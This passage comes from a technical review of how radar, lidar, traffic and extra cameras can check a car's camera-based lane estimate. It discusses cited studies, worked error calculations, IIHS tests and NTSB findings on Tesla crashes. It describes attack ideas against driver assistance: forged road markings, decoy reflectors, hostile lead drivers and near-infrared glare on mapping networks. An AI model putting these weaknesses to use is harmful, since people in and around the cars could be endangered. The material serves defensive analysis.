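Finally, the software tracks the curve over time. Lundquist, Orguner and Schön did this with a Kalman filter in *Tracking Stationary Extended Objects for Road Mapping using Radar Measurements*. A guardrail does not move, so its predicted position in fixed coordinates is its last estimated position. A new echo updates the curve only if it passes a gate, a test that rejects measurements too far from the prediction. The filter also stores where each guardrail starts and ends, and moves the ends slightly closer together at every step. New echoes push them out again, so a guardrail that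 the radar no longer detects gradually shrinks.

Setting the width of the gate takes some care. Lundquist, Schön and Gustafsson, in *Situational awareness and road prediction for trajectory control applications*, show that on a line with slope s, an error in the forward distance x also looks like a sideways error. The variance to use is

σ² = σy² + s² · σx² − 2s · σxy

where σx² and σy² are the variances of the forward and sideways errors and σxy is their covariance. A filter that ignores the last two terms can be overconfident, which makes the gate too narrow and causes it to reject genuine echoes.

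### The parallel-barrier model

Guardrails mostly follow the road, so the usual model treats a barrier as a curve parallel to the lane at a constant lateral distance. In terms of the camera's polynomial, the barrier shares the lane's heading and curvature and differs only in its offset:

yb = b0 + l1·x + l2·x² + l3·x³

Parallel arcs have slightly different radii, but the difference is less than 2% for arcs 8 m apart on a bend with a radius of 500 m.

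In *Estimation of the Free Space in Front of a Moving Vehicle*, Lundquist and Schön (2009) tested this model on Swedish highways and rural roads, using a Volvo S80 with a standard 77 GHz radar and a forward camera. They sorted stationary echoes by whether they lay left or right of the lane curve and fitted a cubic to each side. They allowed the barrier's heading and curvature to differ from the lane's by only about 10%. They then removed echoes more than 1.5 lane widths from the fitted curve and refitted it.

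They also used the barrier's offset to count the lanes. For the right side, they took the distance to the barrier, subtracted the distance to the lane line and 2 m for the emergency lane, divided by the lane width and rounded down. With the line 1.8 m away, the barrier 8.4 m away and lanes 3.6 m wide, the result is (8.4 − 1.8 − 2) / 3.6 ≈ 1.3, which rounds down to one more lane on that side.

The 10% rule makes the fit steadier, but it is a serious weakness if the barrier is meant to check the camera. The lane curve came from a filter that combined the camera's lane lines with radar tracks of vehicles ahead. If a forged marking on a straight road turned this curve into a bend with a radius of 500 m, the rule would make the fitted barrier bend by about 2.25 m over the next 50 m. The fitted barrier would then agree with the false lane, even though the guardrail echoes lay in a straight line.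 Vehicle tracks might stop the filter from accepting the whole false bend, but a safer check would fit the barrier without using the lane's shape and then compare the two.

The tracking method of Lundquist, Orguner and Schön depends less on the lane curve, using it only to decide which points could form a new line parallel to the road. After that, only radar echoes update the line. With the same type of car and radar, the method tracked guardrails around a highway exit and on a rural bridge. It lost one rail for a stretch, probably because the road dipped and the beam passed over the rail. It also picked up a fence behind the bridge, but with a large uncertainty.

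Both Swedish papers illustrate their results with individual traffic scenes and do not report position errors. They call the results "surprisingly good at times". They show that an ordinary production radar can detect and follow guardrails, but give no basis for choosing how much disagreement with a camera should trigger an alarm.

### Estimates that leave the camera out

In *Probabilistic road estimation and lane association using radar detections*, Adam, Schubert and colleagues (2011) investigated whether radar alone could estimate the course of the road. They combined stationary echoes from the road border with tracks of moving vehicles and compared the result with a conventional camera method. This is a better starting point than the Swedish model for catching a forged marking, because no step of the road estimate uses the marking.

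The later design in *Road Boundary Estimation Using Sparse Automotive Radar Inputs* (2023) needs even less information. It assumes only that the car is between two road boundaries, that each is roughly a straight line or a circular arc, and that the motion between scans is known. It estimates that motion from the radar data.

Feng trained a neural network to mark the drivable area between guardrails on German-style highway recordings, using 6,673 radar scans divided into squares about 13 cm wide.

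Training and validation used 80% of the scans, and testing used the rest. The best version of the network found 95% of the true area, and 88% of the area it marked was correct. Feng calls this area a lane, but it could be 20 m wide, enough for several lanes. The network also needed guardrails on both sides, and it was meant to mark no lane when there was a rail on only one. This is the right behaviour for a check, since a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one.

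*Road boundary detection for run-off road prevention* (2013) describes a system in which a camera finds painted lines and the edge of the road surface, and a radar finds barriers. The system tracks each of these separately so that it can represent exits and laybys, where an edge leaves the lane. It then combines all the measurements in one Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the more confident source. A camera that is confident about a forged line would probably pull the joint road estimate towards it, so the separate barrier track is more useful for checking the camera.

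### Curbs in lidar data

Town streets often have curbs instead of guardrails, and lidar can find the curbs by their shape. If a lidar is 1.8 m above the road and a curb is 12 cm high, a beam that would otherwise reach the road 10 m away hits the top of the curb's face about 0.67 m short of that point (10 × 0.12 / 1.8). That is more than 20 times the lidar's distance error of 2 to 3 cm.

Software usually searches along each scan line for a sudden step in height between neighbouring points, keeps the steps that line up along the road, and fits a curve through them. Comparing neighbouring points matters because a car pitches as it brakes. If the nose dips by half a degree, the road 20 m ahead appears to shift by 17 cm, more than the height of the curb. Neighbouring points shift by almost the same amount, so the step between them barely changes.

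*Lane Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles using Vision and LIDAR* (Huang, 2010) combines curbs with painted lines to estimate all the lanes near a car. Early versions of its methods guided a driverless Land Rover at up to 40 km/h through the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a 90 km race on urban roads. Huang later evaluated the methods on 44 km of road with hand-labelled lanes.

Lidar would detect the kind of true boundary that openpilot fell back on in the canopy-shadow study, without relying on the camera image. It cannot detect the curb where parked cars hide it, where the curb drops for a driveway, or where snow has buried it.

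### One degree of bearing error

Radar measures distance much more accurately than bearing. Feng's prototype could separate objects 14 cm apart in distance, but a small error in angle becomes a large sideways error far from the car. With a bearing error of 1°, an echo 20 m away is 20 × sin 1° = 0.35 m out of place. At 50 m, the error is 0.87 m, nearly as large as the 0.9 m gap between a centred car and its lane line. Lundquist and Schön gave distant echoes less weight for this reason.

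Averaging reduces random errors, so nine echoes at 50 m, each with a typical error of 0.87 m, would give an average with an error of about 0.29 m. Averaging does not correct the error from a radar mounted slightly crooked on the car. A radar turned by 1° makes the entire guardrail appear to diverge by 1°, just as a false heading in the lane estimate would. Software has to estimate and remove this constant error before it can use the barrier's heading as a check.

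Bends are easier to check, because an error in bearing rotates a straight line without bending it. At 50 m, the false bend with a radius of 500 m is 2.5 m off a straight road, nearly three times the sideways error from 1° of bearing. At 20 m it is 0.4 m off, and the error is 0.35 m. Radar is therefore more useful for checking a bend well ahead, where lidar has few points on each painted line, and lidar is more useful close to the car.

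### How much a road edge can rule out

If a barrier is used only as a limit, it contradicts a false lane only where that lane runs into it. A false lane that stays on the carriageway, the paved surface between the road edges, passes the test. The table uses the same false bend, a 3.6 m lane, a camera that estimates the lane 50 m ahead, and a radar that locates the barrier perfectly. The car follows the false lane, and its wheels reach the true line after 30 m.

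| Space between true line and barrier | Distance at which the false line hits the barrier | Distance driven before the conflict is within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m (narrow strip) | 32 m | 0 m |
| 3 m (shoulder) | 55 m | 5 m |
| 6.6 m (one lane and a shoulder) | 81 m | 31 m |
| 10.2 m (two lanes and a shoulder) | 101 m | 51 m |

The conflict between forged markings and a barrier appears in time if the barrier is close by, but if there is another lane in between, it appears just after the car has left its own lane, when the car may already be in another vehicle's path.

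Comparing shapes detects the false bend sooner. If the barrier is straight and the camera's lane bends, the distance between them changes by 2.5 m within 50 m of the start of the bend, however far away the barrier is. The parallel model also assumes that this distance is constant, so if the lane line was 6.6 m from the barrier for the last kilometre and the gap starts to shrink, either the lane estimate or the road has changed. Neither test can identify the correct lane without a history, because a false lane exactly one lane width to the side is just as parallel to the barrier.

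Guardrails, barriers and curbs can't always expose a forged lane, as the sticker attack at the crossroads shows. On an undivided road, the oncoming lane where the Tesla ended up lies between the two road edges, and a crossroads has gaps in its edges.

### Missing and misleading edges

Many roads have no barrier. Lundquist and Schön point out that a forest returns fewer echoes than a guardrail or concrete wall, so they rated the quality of each road border by the number and spread of its echoes. A system could ignore a border when its quality is low, but it would then have no road-edge check there.

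At exits, the barrier turns away from the lane. A border drawn straight across an exit could make a collision-avoidance system brake a car that was leaving the highway normally, so Lundquist and Schön removed sections of border supported by too few echoes. In one example, this left a gap on the right from 48 to 73 m ahead, while a vehicle in front hid the guardrail on the left from about 70 m onwards. Beyond 48 m, the car therefore had a border on at most one side at any given distance, and the camera also had to interpret lines that split on this stretch.

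Wide shoulders and walls cause a different error. The lane-counting formula treats a shoulder 5.6 m wide as another lane. A noise barrier several metres from the road returns many consistent echoes, which the Swedish system could not distinguish from a guardrail's. Lundquist and Schön suggested adding camera information, but that would bring back the camera's errors. In another case, a concrete wall on the opposite side of the highway shifted the fitted border until they applied the 10% rule. That rule would also make the barrier estimate follow a forged lane, so a camera-free fit needs another way to reject echoes from such walls.

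Barriers may not run parallel to the lane at roadworks, because crews can place temporary ones across the old lanes at an angle. Such a barrier still limits where the car can go, but a disagreement with the painted lines no longer suggests a forgery. Plastic barriers may also return less power than steel ones.

Vehicles add false edges and hide real ones. In Feng's tests, dense echoes from a vehicle near the reflectors caused the grouping software to discard three genuine reflector points. Metal surfaces can also act as mirrors for radar, so an echo arrives by an indirect path and appears to come from somewhere else. Guardrail echoes also interfere with vehicle tracking, and Li and Zhu (2023), in *An Road Boundary Detection Algorithm Based on Radar*, fit a curve to the guardrail to remove its echoes from the traffic data.

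Someone could also place decoy reflectors to imitate a road edge. The Swedish experiments used ordinary roads without decoys. Feng's work comes closer to testing them, because the reflectors on the test field were placed to form a lane and the software treated them as lane borders. A stationary echo therefore shows that something reflective is present, but not that it is a barrier. To get a forged marking past the check, however, the decoys would have to match the camera's false lane, and the real guardrail would still return its own echoes. A conflict between the two sets of echoes would be a reason to treat the car's lane estimate as unreliable and return control to the driver.

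## Lead vehicles and surrounding traffic as evidence of the lane

Vehicles ahead can show where the lane goes, whereas a guardrail only rules out some paths. If the vehicles drive straight on while the camera reports a bend, the car has evidence that the camera is wrong. But drivers also change lanes and take exits, and vehicles that steer by their own cameras may be fooled by the same forged markings, so the vehicle ahead does not always follow the lane.

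### From a tracked vehicle to a lane measurement

Tracking software uses radar, a camera or both to estimate each vehicle's position and velocity, and the direction of the velocity gives its heading. A driver who keeps to the lane travels along it, so the vehicle's heading should match the lane's heading at that distance. In terms of the camera's polynomial, the lane's heading at distance x is

θ(x) = l1 + 2·l2·x + 3·l3·x²

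On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a vehicle 50 m ahead should therefore point 0.1 rad (5.7°) to the left.

The lead vehicle's path gives more information than its heading at one moment. Software can store its past positions, correct them for the car's own movement and join them into a trail. The trail covers the road between the two vehicles, which the car is about to drive.

Few drivers stay exactly in the middle, and a vehicle can be up to 0.9 m off centre without touching a line, so a single vehicle is poor evidence of the lane's offset. It is better evidence of the lane's shape, because a driver who hugs one side shifts the whole trail by about the same amount. Even so, at 40 m, either a heading error of 1° or a sideways drift of 0.35 m looks like a bend with a radius of about 2.3 km.

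### One filter for the road and the traffic

Eidehall, Gustafsson and Pohl (2007), in *Joint road geometry estimation and vehicle tracking*, used a single filter to track other vehicles and estimate the lane. They compared its output with the true road in varying road and weather conditions and found that the sideways movement of vehicles ahead could improve the estimate of the road's shape.

Schön, Eidehall and Gustafsson, in *Lane departure detection for improved road geometry estimation*, a 2006 paper on the same approach, set out the equations. The camera supplies the lane's width, offset, heading and curvature, and the radar supplies the positions of vehicles. For each vehicle, the filter also estimates yi, its sideways position relative to the centre of the car's own lane. On a bend of constant curvature, the sideways position that the radar measures is approximately

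y = m0 + l1·x + l2·x² + yi

where m0 is the offset of the lane's centre from the car. The filter assumes that yi stays constant, because drivers normally keep to their lanes.

If a vehicle 40 m ahead shifts 0.8 m to the left, the filter can attribute the shift to the road by raising l2 by 0.0005, which corresponds to a bend with a radius of 1 km, or to the driver by raising yi by 0.8 m. The split is determined by the setting Qlat, the variance of the random sideways movement that the filter allows each vehicle. When Qlat is low, nearly all of the shift goes into the road's curvature, and raising Qlat puts much more of it into the vehicle's position.

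Schön and colleagues tried both settings on recorded traffic. As the car left a bend with a radius of about 560 m, the low setting followed the change in curvature much better than the high setting, which lagged. Shortly afterwards, one of the two vehicles ahead changed lanes, and the filter with the low setting estimated curvature that was not there.

Lundquist and Schön's *Joint Ego-Motion and Road Geometry Estimation* extended this work by estimating the car's own motion together with the road's shape, using radar, a camera, and steering, wheel-speed and inertial sensors.

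### A bend or a lane change

A lane change can look like a bend for over a second. Take a vehicle that moves 3.6 m sideways over T = 5 seconds at 30 m/s, along a smooth path:

y(t) = 1.8 · (1 − cos(πt / T))

The lead car's sideways speed peaks halfway through the lane change, at 1.8π/5 = 1.13 m/s. Dividing by its forward speed of 30 m/s gives a heading of about 0.038 rad, or 2.2°, relative to the lane. A lead car 40 m ahead would have the same heading on a bend with a radius of 40 / 0.038, or about 1.1 km. If the following car steered along such a bend while its lane was straight, it would use up its 0.9 m margin in about 1.5 seconds.

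The lead vehicle's position gives a second estimate of the radius, because a bend of radius R moves the lane sideways by x²/(2R) at a distance x ahead. The table compares the two estimates.

| Time into the lane change | Sideways shift | Heading | Radius implied by heading | Radius implied by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.09 m | 0.012 rad | 3.4 km | 9.1 km |
| 1.25 s | 0.53 m | 0.027 rad | 1.5 km | 1.5 km |
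| 2.5 s | 1.80 m | 0.038 rad | 1.1 km | 0.4 km |
| 3.75 s | 3.07 m | 0.027 rad | 1.5 km | 0.3 km |

After 1.25 seconds the two radii agree, so neither heading nor position distinguishes the lane change from a real bend. By 2.5 seconds the vehicle is about 1 m further to the side than it would be on a bend that gave it the same heading. The ambiguity lasts about as long as a car following the false bend would take to use up its margin.

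Schön and colleagues resolved it with a statistical test called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The test uses the residual ε, the difference between a vehicle's measured and predicted bearing. Multiplying by the distance r turns the angle into a sideways distance, s = |ε·r|, so that a half-metre shift counts the same near the car as far away. At each step, the software updates a running total:

g = previous g + s − ν

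Here ν is an allowance for normal wandering. If g falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. If g passes a threshold, the software treats the vehicle as leaving its lane and raises Qlat for that vehicle for the duration of a typical lane change. It then reruns the filter from the last reset with the higher value, which removes most of the error that built up before the alarm.

In 35 minutes of real traffic, the test detected 35 lane departures, missed 3 and raised 27 false alarms, about one every 78 seconds. Most of the false alarms occurred when the test mistook a sharp bend for a lane change. Schön and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem, because a false alarm only makes the filter rely less on one vehicle for a few seconds, while a missed lane change noticeably distorts the estimated curvature.

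They also rejected running two models side by side and averaging them, since a vehicle is either changing lanes or not. Fatemi, Hammarstrand and Svensson later used several models at once in *Road Geometry Estimation Using a Precise Clothoid Road Model*, and report a more accurate road estimate than an existing method in some highway scenarios.

In the last bend of a five-minute recording from their data, there were no vehicles ahead, and the filter could detect the bend reliably only once the car was in it.

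### Lane points on either side of each vehicle

Abramov, Bayer and colleagues at Continental, a car-parts supplier, took a more flexible approach in *Multi-Lane Perception Using Feature Fusion Based on GraphSLAM* (2017). They collected points that probably lie on lane lines and then fitted the lanes, rather than assuming one shape for the whole road from the start. Two cameras supplied points on painted lines. Radar and camera tracks of vehicles supplied the rest, with one point placed half a lane width to each side of each vehicle.

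The method then adjusts all the points, along with the car's recent positions, to minimise the total disagreement between them. One constraint keeps each vehicle's left and right points a lane width apart, and another keeps successive points on the same side in line. A lane change breaks the second constraint, so the software can drop individual links between points when keeping them would add more to the total than dropping them. The trail then splits into a piece in the old lane and a piece in the new one.

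Abramov and colleagues tested the method on 24 km of highway driving in average traffic. The errors below are root mean square errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

| Distance ahead | Error in the car's own lane | Error in the neighbouring lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.10 m | 0.21 m |
| 40 m | 0.18 m | 0.27 m |
| 80 m | 0.42 m | 0.50 m |
| 120 m | 0.64 m | 0.99 m |

At 40 m, a false bend of 500 m radius departs from a straight road by 1.6 m, about nine times the error in the car's own lane. But the error figures come from roads where the cameras were working normally, so they do not show how well traffic alone would locate the lane. The reference map also came partly from lane lines that the production camera had detected, so a constant error in that camera could appear in both the map and the estimates compared with it.

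The results are more informative about distance. The production camera could follow lines for up to 90 m, and the combined method could follow them for up to 120 m. At long range, the estimate of the car's own lane depended mostly on the vehicle directly in front and the high-resolution camera's view up to that vehicle. In one scene, the right-hand line was missing and the method found the lane only because it was tracking a truck ahead.

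The method was weak at exits and junctions. Its final step fits one curve to the whole road and gives each lane its own offset from that curve, so it cannot fully represent a ramp that bends away.

### Lanes from many tracks

With enough vehicles, software can find lanes without using road markings. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) did this for a monitored stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, where the traffic data did not specify lanes. At each of 20 sites, the researchers plotted how often vehicles passed at each position across the road. The plots peaked where most vehicles drove, and the dips between peaks served as lane dividers. The researchers checked the dividers by eye and corrected or dropped a few, mostly near ramps and in outer lanes with little traffic.

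A single car sees too few vehicles at once to build such a plot, but a fleet can collect the tracks over time. In *ARETE*, Fritz (2026) trained a neural network to predict lane centre lines and dividers from crowdsourced vehicle tracks alone. *Enhancing Lane Segment Perception and Topology Reasoning with Crowdsourcing Trajectory Priors* (2024) uses such tracks as prior knowledge for a network that detects lanes. In *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations*, Henrysson and Elster (2026) combine vehicle trails with map data and road features.

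Unlike a live lead vehicle, tracks that a fleet recorded last month cannot be affected by a marking that somebody put down yesterday, and they are available to check the camera even when the road is empty. However, roadworks can move the real lane, and old tracks would then contradict a camera that was right.

### Vehicles ahead of a forged marking

A human driver ahead should usually provide independent evidence of the lane, because someone who mistakes a forged marking for dirt or sunlight keeps following the real lane. The evidence is less certain when the forgery uses real paint or tape. Where the true lines stop, as at the crossroads in the Tesla sticker test, a human driver might also follow a clean new line, particularly at night.

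The vehicle ahead can also hide the forgery. At a gap of 25 m, it blocks the camera's view of the middle of the lane beyond that distance. A marking there comes into view only about 0.8 seconds before a car at 30 m/s reaches it, which leaves fewer frames to mislead the lane detector. The side lines stay visible to about 50 m, because a vehicle 1.8 m wide covers only half the width of the lane. Sato and colleagues assumed a clear road ahead, so their success rates do not apply when a vehicle blocks the view.

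The value of a lead vehicle as a check depends on how the software combines the evidence. A joint filter like the one of Schön and colleagues uses the camera's curvature as one of its measurements. Suppose a forged marking makes the camera report a bend with a radius of 500 m while a vehicle 40 m ahead drives straight on. Relative to the false lane, that vehicle would appear to slide 1.6 m towards the outside of the bend. The CUSUM test would probably treat it as a vehicle leaving its lane and raise its Qlat, and the filter would then rely even more on the camera. Such a false alarm does little harm on an ordinary road, but here it would remove the best evidence against the forgery.

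The method of Abramov and colleagues has a similar weakness. When it fits the course of the road, it discards points that lie far from the rest. The production camera adds a point every 2 m along both lines, so the method could well discard the points from a single lead vehicle. It also accepts a vehicle only after at least one radar and one camera measurement have confirmed it. If a strong light blinded the camera, the method could not use newly detected vehicles when the car needed them most. A radar-only track would avoid this, but with less certainty that the object is a vehicle.

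A safer design would estimate the road's shape from traffic without using the camera's lane lines, then compare the estimate with those lines, as with guardrails. The comparison is much stronger with several vehicles, because they all begin to turn at the same place on a real bend, whereas drivers change lanes at different times. If three vehicles in three lanes all appear to leave their lanes at once and in the same direction, the lane estimate is probably wrong.

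Traffic is weaker evidence when the vehicle ahead runs the same lane-keeping software as the car. A forgery could steer both the same way, and the lead vehicle's path would confirm the false lane. If, for example, one vehicle in ten used that software and any forgery that fooled the car also fooled those vehicles, a single lead vehicle would be wrong in 10% of attacks, however reliable it is on ordinary roads. With three vehicles whose drivers decide separately whether to use the software, at least two would be wrong in about 3% of attacks. If half of all vehicles used it, the majority of three would be wrong half the time, no better than a single vehicle.

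If a car steers by the vehicle in front, a hostile driver in that vehicle can lead it out of its lane by moving over slowly, without forging any markings. The risk is smaller if the system uses traffic only to check the camera's lane estimate, never to replace it. The hostile driver could then cause a false alarm and force a handover, which can be dangerous in heavy traffic, but could not choose where the car goes. The lead vehicle's movement would also conflict with the paths of other vehicles and the position of the road edge.

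### What happened on real roads

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, tested five cars with driver assistance. IIHS (2018) reports that the cars may steer by the vehicle ahead at low speeds, or when it blocks the camera's view of the lines. In slow traffic, some of them tended to follow a vehicle into an exit lane when the driver meant to stay on the road. This happened without anyone trying to mislead the cars, because the vehicle ahead had a different destination and, at that speed, the system had no lane lines to show that that vehicle was leaving.

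The institute also tested steering on open roads with no other vehicles around, using three curves and three hills. The curves had radii of roughly 400 to 610 m, and the lane lines disappeared from view as the car reached the crest of each hill.

| Car | Stayed in lane on curves | Stayed in lane on hills |
|---|---|---|
| BMW 5-series (2017) | 3 of 16 runs | 0 of 14 |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class (2017) | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 |
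| Tesla Model 3 (2018) | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Tesla Model S (2016) | 17 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Volvo S90 (2018) | 9 of 17 | 9 of 16 |

The Model S swerved left and right at the crests until it regained its position in the lane. A vehicle ahead might have helped there, but the roads were empty. A car also cannot reject a false bend of 500 m radius as too sharp, because that radius is well within the range of real bends on these roads. The software versions are old, so the results are weak evidence about the cars' successors.

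A fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018 shows a lead vehicle's path contradicting a lane estimate. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes it in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). A Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following a sedan at about 25 m and about 105 km/h, near where an exit lane splits off to the left. A gore, a paved triangle not meant for traffic, lies between the two lanes and ends at a concrete barrier with a crash cushion in front of it.

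Autopilot's steering function, Autosteer, used both the lane markings and the vehicle directly ahead. 5.9 seconds before impact, it steered the Tesla left towards the gore. Two seconds later, the car was fully inside the gore and its cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead. The car sped up from 100 km/h towards its set speed of 121 km/h and hit the crash cushion at 114 km/h. Dashcam video from another car showed that the sedan the Tesla had been following continued in the original lane.

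The markings here were genuine, but the line on the right of the gore was worn. Tesla's engineers thought the system had probably lost its lane prediction briefly, picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. The exact cause remains unknown, but the NTSB attributed the steering error to limitations in the software that processed the camera images.

If the gore widened evenly, the sedan was about 3 m to the right of the Tesla's path when the cruise control lost it. From the Tesla, this would look much like the sedan changing lanes to the right. The Tesla's own steering could have distinguished the two cases, because the Tesla had just turned left and the sedan had not. An alarm at that point would have left 3.9 seconds before impact, more than an average driver's 2.5-second reaction time. It is uncertain whether an alarm would have helped this driver, because the car detected no hands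 on the wheel in the last six seconds and he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. On two earlier trips, Autosteer had steered left in what appeared to be the same area, and the driver, with his hands on the wheel, had corrected it within two seconds.

The NTSB also investigated a crash two months earlier in Culver City, California, in which a Tesla on Autopilot was again following another vehicle. That vehicle moved right to avoid a fire truck parked across the lane. The Tesla stayed in the lane, accelerated and hit the truck at 50 km/h. The lead vehicle's sideways move was evidence of an obstacle rather than a bend. Software that classifies such a move as a lane change and then ignores the vehicle discards that warning.

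In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the system detects unusual lane lines or finds neither a valid lane nor a vehicle ahead. The NTSB could not say whether the software changes Tesla made after the Mountain View crash would have prevented it.

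## Why more cameras add little against a mark on the road

A car with several cameras can compare their images of the same stretch of road without radar, lidar or other traffic. This is effective against a light that dazzles one lens, but does very little against paint, tape, a printed patch or a shadow, because the mark is actually on the road and every camera that sees it records it in the same place.

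### One mark, one place on the ground

Software compares cameras by redrawing each picture as a view from above, which is called inverse perspective mapping. Every pixel corresponds to a ray that leaves the lens in a known direction, and on a flat road the ray meets the ground at one point. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (2014) describes the calculation, which needs the camera's focal length, optical centre, height above the road and viewing angles. Positions in the resulting view do not depend on the lens or on where the camera sits. In *3D-LaneNet* (2018), a network that finds lanes in three dimensions, each pixel of the top view stands for a fixed position on the road.

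Suppose a forged line on the road passes through a point 20 m ahead. A left and a right camera view that point from different positions, but both map it to the same spot on the ground. Adding a third camera or spacing the cameras farther apart does not change this. Subtracting one top view from the other therefore shows no difference at the forged line, just as it shows none at a real one.

A point above the road behaves differently. If the camera is at height H and the point at height h, the ray has dropped by only H − h when it passes the point, and it must drop by the full H to reach the ground. It therefore lands further away. A point at a true distance x appears on the ground at

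x̄ = x · H / (H − h)

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Gen-LaneNet*, derive the same ratio for lanes on hilly roads and show that it applies to sideways distances as well as forward ones. Two cameras a distance b apart stretch the scene by the same factor but from different starting points, so they put the raised point in two different spots. The gap between the spots is

b · h / (H − h)

and does not depend on how far ahead the point is. The table assumes two cameras 1.4 m above the road and 0.3 m apart.

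| Object 20 m ahead | Height | Distance at which it maps to the ground | Gap between the two cameras' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow or projected light | 0 | 20.0 m | 0 |
| Thick road paint | 4 mm | 20.1 m | 0.9 mm |
| Top of a curb | 12 cm | 21.9 m | 2.8 cm |
| Top of a guardrail | 75 cm | 43.1 m | 35 cm |

A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50° view covers about 1.5 cm of road per pixel at 20 m. At that distance, the two positions of the curb are about two pixels apart, and the two positions of the paint are less than a tenth of a pixel apart. Tape and printed patches are thinner than the paint, so their positions differ even less.

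*Vision-Based Road Detection in Automotive Systems*, by Broggi and Bertè, discusses how a lane-detection system could also detect obstacles by comparing top views of the road from a pair of stereo cameras. The two views match if and only if the road is flat, so a mismatch would make the system stop detecting lanes and warn the driver. A forged line on a flat road would produce a perfect match, and the system would keep detecting lanes.

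Other obstacle detectors use the same geometry. In *Developing a Purely Visual Based Obstacle Detection using Inverse Perspective Mapping* (2018), toy ducks and a traffic cone appear heavily distorted in the top view, which makes them easy to find. The stereo system in *Obstacle Detection Quality as a Problem-Oriented Approach to Stereo Vision Algorithms Estimation* (2018) measures depth with two lenses 75 cm apart. It removes the road plane from its depth map before it looks for objects, so it would discard a forged line along with the real ones.

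The flat-road assumption also causes disagreements unrelated to forgery. If braking tips the nose of the car down by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the software places the road 20 m ahead at nearly 23 m. The two cameras then disagree by about 4 cm, more than they would about a curb. The error affects true and forged lines at that distance equally, so it does not reveal which is forged. The start of a hill has a similar effect.

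### Glare in one lens

Comparing overlapping cameras can help detect tampering with a single image. If a beam of light washes out part of the left camera's picture, the right camera still shows an ordinary road, and the two top views disagree. *AD²* (2026) uses this idea to detect attacks on driving networks that take pictures from three overlapping cameras. Its classifier learns how the three views normally agree with each other and how they change over time, and flags departures from both patterns. A mark physically on the road is consistent across the cameras and stays in place as the car approaches, so the detector has much less evidence of an attack.

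Surround cameras also overlap less than their number suggests. Six cameras with a 75° view each cover 450°, which is 90° more than a full circle. With even spacing, each neighbouring pair shares about 15°, and three-quarters of all directions appear in only one camera. The front-left camera's view starts 22.5° to the left of straight ahead, so it sees the left line of the car's own lane, 1.8 m to the side, only up to about 4 m ahead. Farther ahead, only the front camera sees the line. A stereo pair, or two forward cameras with different lenses, would cover the road ahead twice and could detect glare in one of the cameras.

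### True lines beside and behind the car

Cameras that point elsewhere are more useful because they show the road outside the forgery. A side camera can measure the lateral offset l0, the distance to the real line next to the car, without using the road ahead. The corrupted lane departure warning in the Camry experiment had no such measurement.

The check leaves little time to correct the steering. A car following a false bend with a radius of 500 m drifts 0.3 m sideways in the first 17 m. If the check tolerates 0.3 m of ordinary wandering, it would respond at that point, and at 30 m/s the wheels would reach the line 0.4 seconds later. A false heading of one degree would leave a little over a second. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds could not react in time in either case, though an automatic steering correction might be fast enough. The method also fails where the true lines stop, as they did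 at the crossroads in the Tesla sticker test.

A rear camera shows the lane the car has just driven. Extending those lines forwards gives a second estimate of the car's offset and heading, which can contradict a false line that starts off to one side but not a false bend, because the lane behind the car would look the same at the start of a real bend.

### Six cameras, one map and a recovery

Networks for online map construction already combine the front, side and rear views. They use live sensor data, often from six cameras, to draw the lane dividers and road boundaries around the car as seen from above. In *TwinIR*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested three such networks against near-infrared light, which people barely perceive but many image sensors record. Roadside sources shone the light into the cameras. Nothing lay on the road and no false line appeared there, so this was interference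 with the cameras, not a forged marking.

The main experiment used 100 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings made with six cameras. The frames all show asymmetric road layouts, such as forks, and *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* had used the same ones. Hu and colleagues digitally added the glare to the images to try to make a curved road boundary look straight, then counted how often planning software could no longer reach a valid destination.

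| Network | No interference | One source | Two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27% | 44% | 55% |
| MGMap | 26% | 40% | 51% |
| DAMap | 26% | 41% | 53% |
| Average | 26.33% | 41.67% | 53.00% |

One glare source often failed because, when it hid part of one boundary, the network still redrew the bend correctly from another boundary in view. A second source disturbed that other boundary too. In a companion test, which moved a turn closer to the car, the share of unsafe planned paths averaged 12.33% without interference, 26.00% with one source and 31.67% with two. Adding a third, fourth and fifth source hardly lowered map accuracy further.

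The protection therefore came from a different part of the road, not from a second picture of the same part. This is the best evidence that side and rear views help at all, and it also shows how little redundant information these networks had. Another part of the road can also mislead the network. At a fork, where one road edge runs straight while another bends away, an untouched straight edge made it easier for the network to draw the bending one straight.

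Hu and colleagues also tried the method on a real vehicle in a closed field. The maps changed as intended, but the results cover individual scenes and include no success rate. The vehicle's four lidars served only to trigger an emergency stop and supplied no data to the map.

### Filters and exposure

The field result depends heavily on the cameras used. None of the six had an infrared-cut filter, which keeps near-infrared light off the sensor in most ordinary cameras. When Hu and colleagues photographed the vehicle with the source switched on, a phone's picture showed little change, while a camera that admitted only near-infrared light recorded a clear response. Cameras with the filter should resist this interference far better, so a filtered and an unfiltered camera pointing the same way would record it differently.

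An infrared camera might expose some forged road marks but not others. A printed patch might lose some of its pattern in infrared, depending on its inks. A shadow would still show, because a canopy blocks the sun's near-infrared light as well as its visible light. White paint should still be brighter than asphalt, as it is for lidar. These are predictions from physics, because the experiment used light sources, not road marks.

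A second camera with a shorter exposure could preserve detail around a light that saturates the first, but it would not help against a mark in ordinary daylight. Changing the exposure brightens or darkens the whole picture, so a stripe twice as bright as the road around it stays twice as bright. Hu and colleagues left automatic exposure on throughout, and the interference still altered the map.

### A second network

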